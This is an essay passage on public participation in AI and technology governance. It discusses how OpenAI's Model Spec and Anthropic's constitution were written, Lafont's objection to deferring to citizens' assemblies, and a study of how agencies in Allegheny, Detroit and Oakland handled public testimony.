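OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. The choice of values therefore matters more than it did when the document was mostly specific rules.

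There is little sign that the public helped to choose the five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries, and will revise it as it learns from research, use and feedback. The summary mentions no public-input exercise. Earlier public input may survive in the text, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credited many earlier changes to feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs". It grouped the three together, so readers can't tell how much came from a representative group and how much from people who wrote in.

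One of the October changes would have been a good topic for an assembly. OpenAI removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious when it retired what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Others may prefer a model that doesn't profess love for anyone. If OpenAI had been required to reply to an assembly, it would at least have had to explain why it considered this a question of style.

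#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic had less public input to respond to, because it didn't ask the public, including Claude's tens of millions of users, about Claude's January 2026 constitution. A small team and outside experts worked on the document, and Landemore notes that the model itself also gave input. Anthropic had said it would probably keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions.

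The company showed in 2023 that it could train a model on principles from the public, so it can't easily argue that the method is impractical. But the new constitution explains its reasoning at length, which would make it harder to assemble from short statements than a list of principles.

#### Why companies keep the final say

The companies have some good reasons. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks that don't show up in a participant's ranking, such as mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends. It also argues that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour, its training and the consequences in their head, which is why dozens of employees contribute to the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution says the company's final authority over Claude's training comes from laws and norms that make it the responsible party, not from special wisdom. If a chatbot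 harms a child, a court will expect the company to answer for it, rather than a citizens' assembly.

These arguments justify a veto, but not an unlimited one. A company could list its grounds for a veto in advance, such as illegality, serious danger or technical impossibility, and adopt everything else, which would be L2. Ovadya and colleagues think companies might gain from such arrangements, because public backing can settle disputes that would otherwise leave managers unable to act, and the arrangements may burden them less than later regulation or lost trust.

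Some critics call the companies' exercises market research. A company that asks people which of four answers they prefer learns, among other things, how to please its customers. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises research that collects views from under-represented groups, because the participants have no power over the final model. Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective control also depends on who takes part at each stage and which design decisions are open to them.

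The label is partly unfair, because companies rarely publish their market research or admit that they overruled it. It is fairer to judge an exercise by whether it includes people who will never be customers, and whether it has ever made the company do something that cost it money. There is little available evidence that exercises have had that second effect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also warns that AI companies with unusual structures meant to serve the public have given in to pressure from those who control their money and computing power. A voluntary promise to adopt public proposals could fail the same way, so regulators may eventually have to require companies to at least reply to them publicly.

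### Lafont's objection to deference

A government or AI company may be wrong to do everything an assembly asks. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens shouldn't have to defer blindly to a small group they didn't choose and can't remove.

She argues that the members of a well-chosen assembly think roughly like everyone else at the start, then hear evidence and change their minds. Organisers regard this change as the main benefit, but it means the members no longer think like everyone else by the end, so their conclusions aren't the public's.

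Suppose that 40% of the public wants to ban chatbot memory for children under 13. An assembly of 100 people starts with the same share in favor, and by the end 70 members support the ban. If the regulator adopts the ban because the assembly supports it, the 60% of the public who oppose it must accept the opinion of 70 strangers. A parent who opposes the ban can't know that she would have changed her mind too, because 30 members heard the same evidence and still disagreed.

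Supporters of sortition reply that everybody had an equal chance of a seat, but that chance is tiny. If a country with 50 million adults ran two assemblies of 100 people every year for 50 years, it would fill 10,000 seats, enough for one adult in 5,000. Supporters also point out that people accept juries' verdicts without having heard the evidence. But a jury applies a law that elected politicians made, while this assembly would be choosing the law.

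A better reply is to give the public reasons instead of asking for trust. If the regulator's decision sets out the arguments that persuaded the assembly, the parent can judge them for herself. A referendum goes further, because voters don't have to defer to anyone. In Ireland, 64% of the members of a citizens' assembly supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, though this was a different question from the one the members answered.

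Lafont would keep assemblies, which she thinks can start public debate, warn about neglected problems, and show when a policy would not survive informed scrutiny. An intermediate body that only advises can accept most of this. Her objection is much stronger from L3 upwards, where the assembly's view replaces other people's.

It can apply at L1 too, if a minister uses a report to end an argument. Warning signs include the minister saying that "the people have decided", citing the percentage without the reasons, or using the assembly to dismiss a poll in which most people disagree. Another is that hardly anyone outside the assembly had heard of it before the decision. The body should then correct the minister in public, even if it likes the policy.

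### How institutions absorb testimony

Lafont worries about recipients that defer too much. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (October 2026), Pandey and Saxena describe recipients that record public input but change almost nothing, which they call the "legibility trap". An institution can account only for what it has written down, and it chooses the categories before anyone speaks. It records comments that fit, such as worries about data security. A demand to abandon the system has no category, so the institution leaves it out or records it as one preference among many.

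They analysed 22 documents from three American cases.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials introduced software that scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect. An official document describes community engagement as a priority and reports six meetings. But another document shows that the outsiders at the early meetings were mostly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, along with a judge. None of the documents lists the families whose records the software uses among the participants. The ethical review covered the accuracy of the software's predictions, but not whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child.

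In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract, and one councillor explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every possible tool. A law passed in 2021 requires a hearing and a council vote on new surveillance technology, but it has an exception for emergencies, and the police decide what counts as one.

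Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four conditions:

- The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The institution that wanted the technology had to prove its case.
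- It had to report every year afterwards.

The law still depended on the police supplying information. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested. Staffing may therefore matter as much as legal powers for an intermediate body.

The study explains how a record can mislead, but three cases chosen for their differences can't show how often this happens. Two researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, without reporting how often they had agreed. Their evidence about the Detroit meeting comes from a local radio station's report rather than the council's minutes, so it is a weaker guide to what the official record left out. The councillor also responded to the dispute, in a sense, by giving more weight to victims of crime, and a council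 hasn't necessarily absorbed an objection if it heard and rejected it.

Still, the risk applies to intermediate bodies as well as to their recipients, because every question, form and summary has categories. Participants in OpenAI's survey could rank four answers and explain themselves, but "this system should not exist" wasn't one of the answers. More detailed records wouldn't have helped, because the options were set before participants responded. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system, and that governments fund independent reviewers.

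| Warning sign | What the body can do |
|---|---|
| The question assumes that the system will go ahead | Add the option of not using it, or refuse the commission |
| The recipient reports how many meetings it held, but not what people said | Publish the main objections in the speakers' own words |
| "The community" turns out to mean professionals | Count separately the people whom the system will affect |
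| The recipient can suspend its promise in an emergency that it defines | Let someone else declare the emergency, and set an end date |
| The reply turns a refusal into a "concern" | Ask the participants who refused whether they recognise their view |

Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeatedly asking people for testimony without giving them a real answer harms them, apart from any harm the technology does. Their evidence is one activist, Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. That is far too little to support their theory of how unanswered requests damage a person's sense of agency, but a body that keeps inviting people to speak to a recipient that never answers still wastes their goodwill and its own. If a recipient misses its deadline, the body should say so publicly and accept no new commission from that recipient until it replies.
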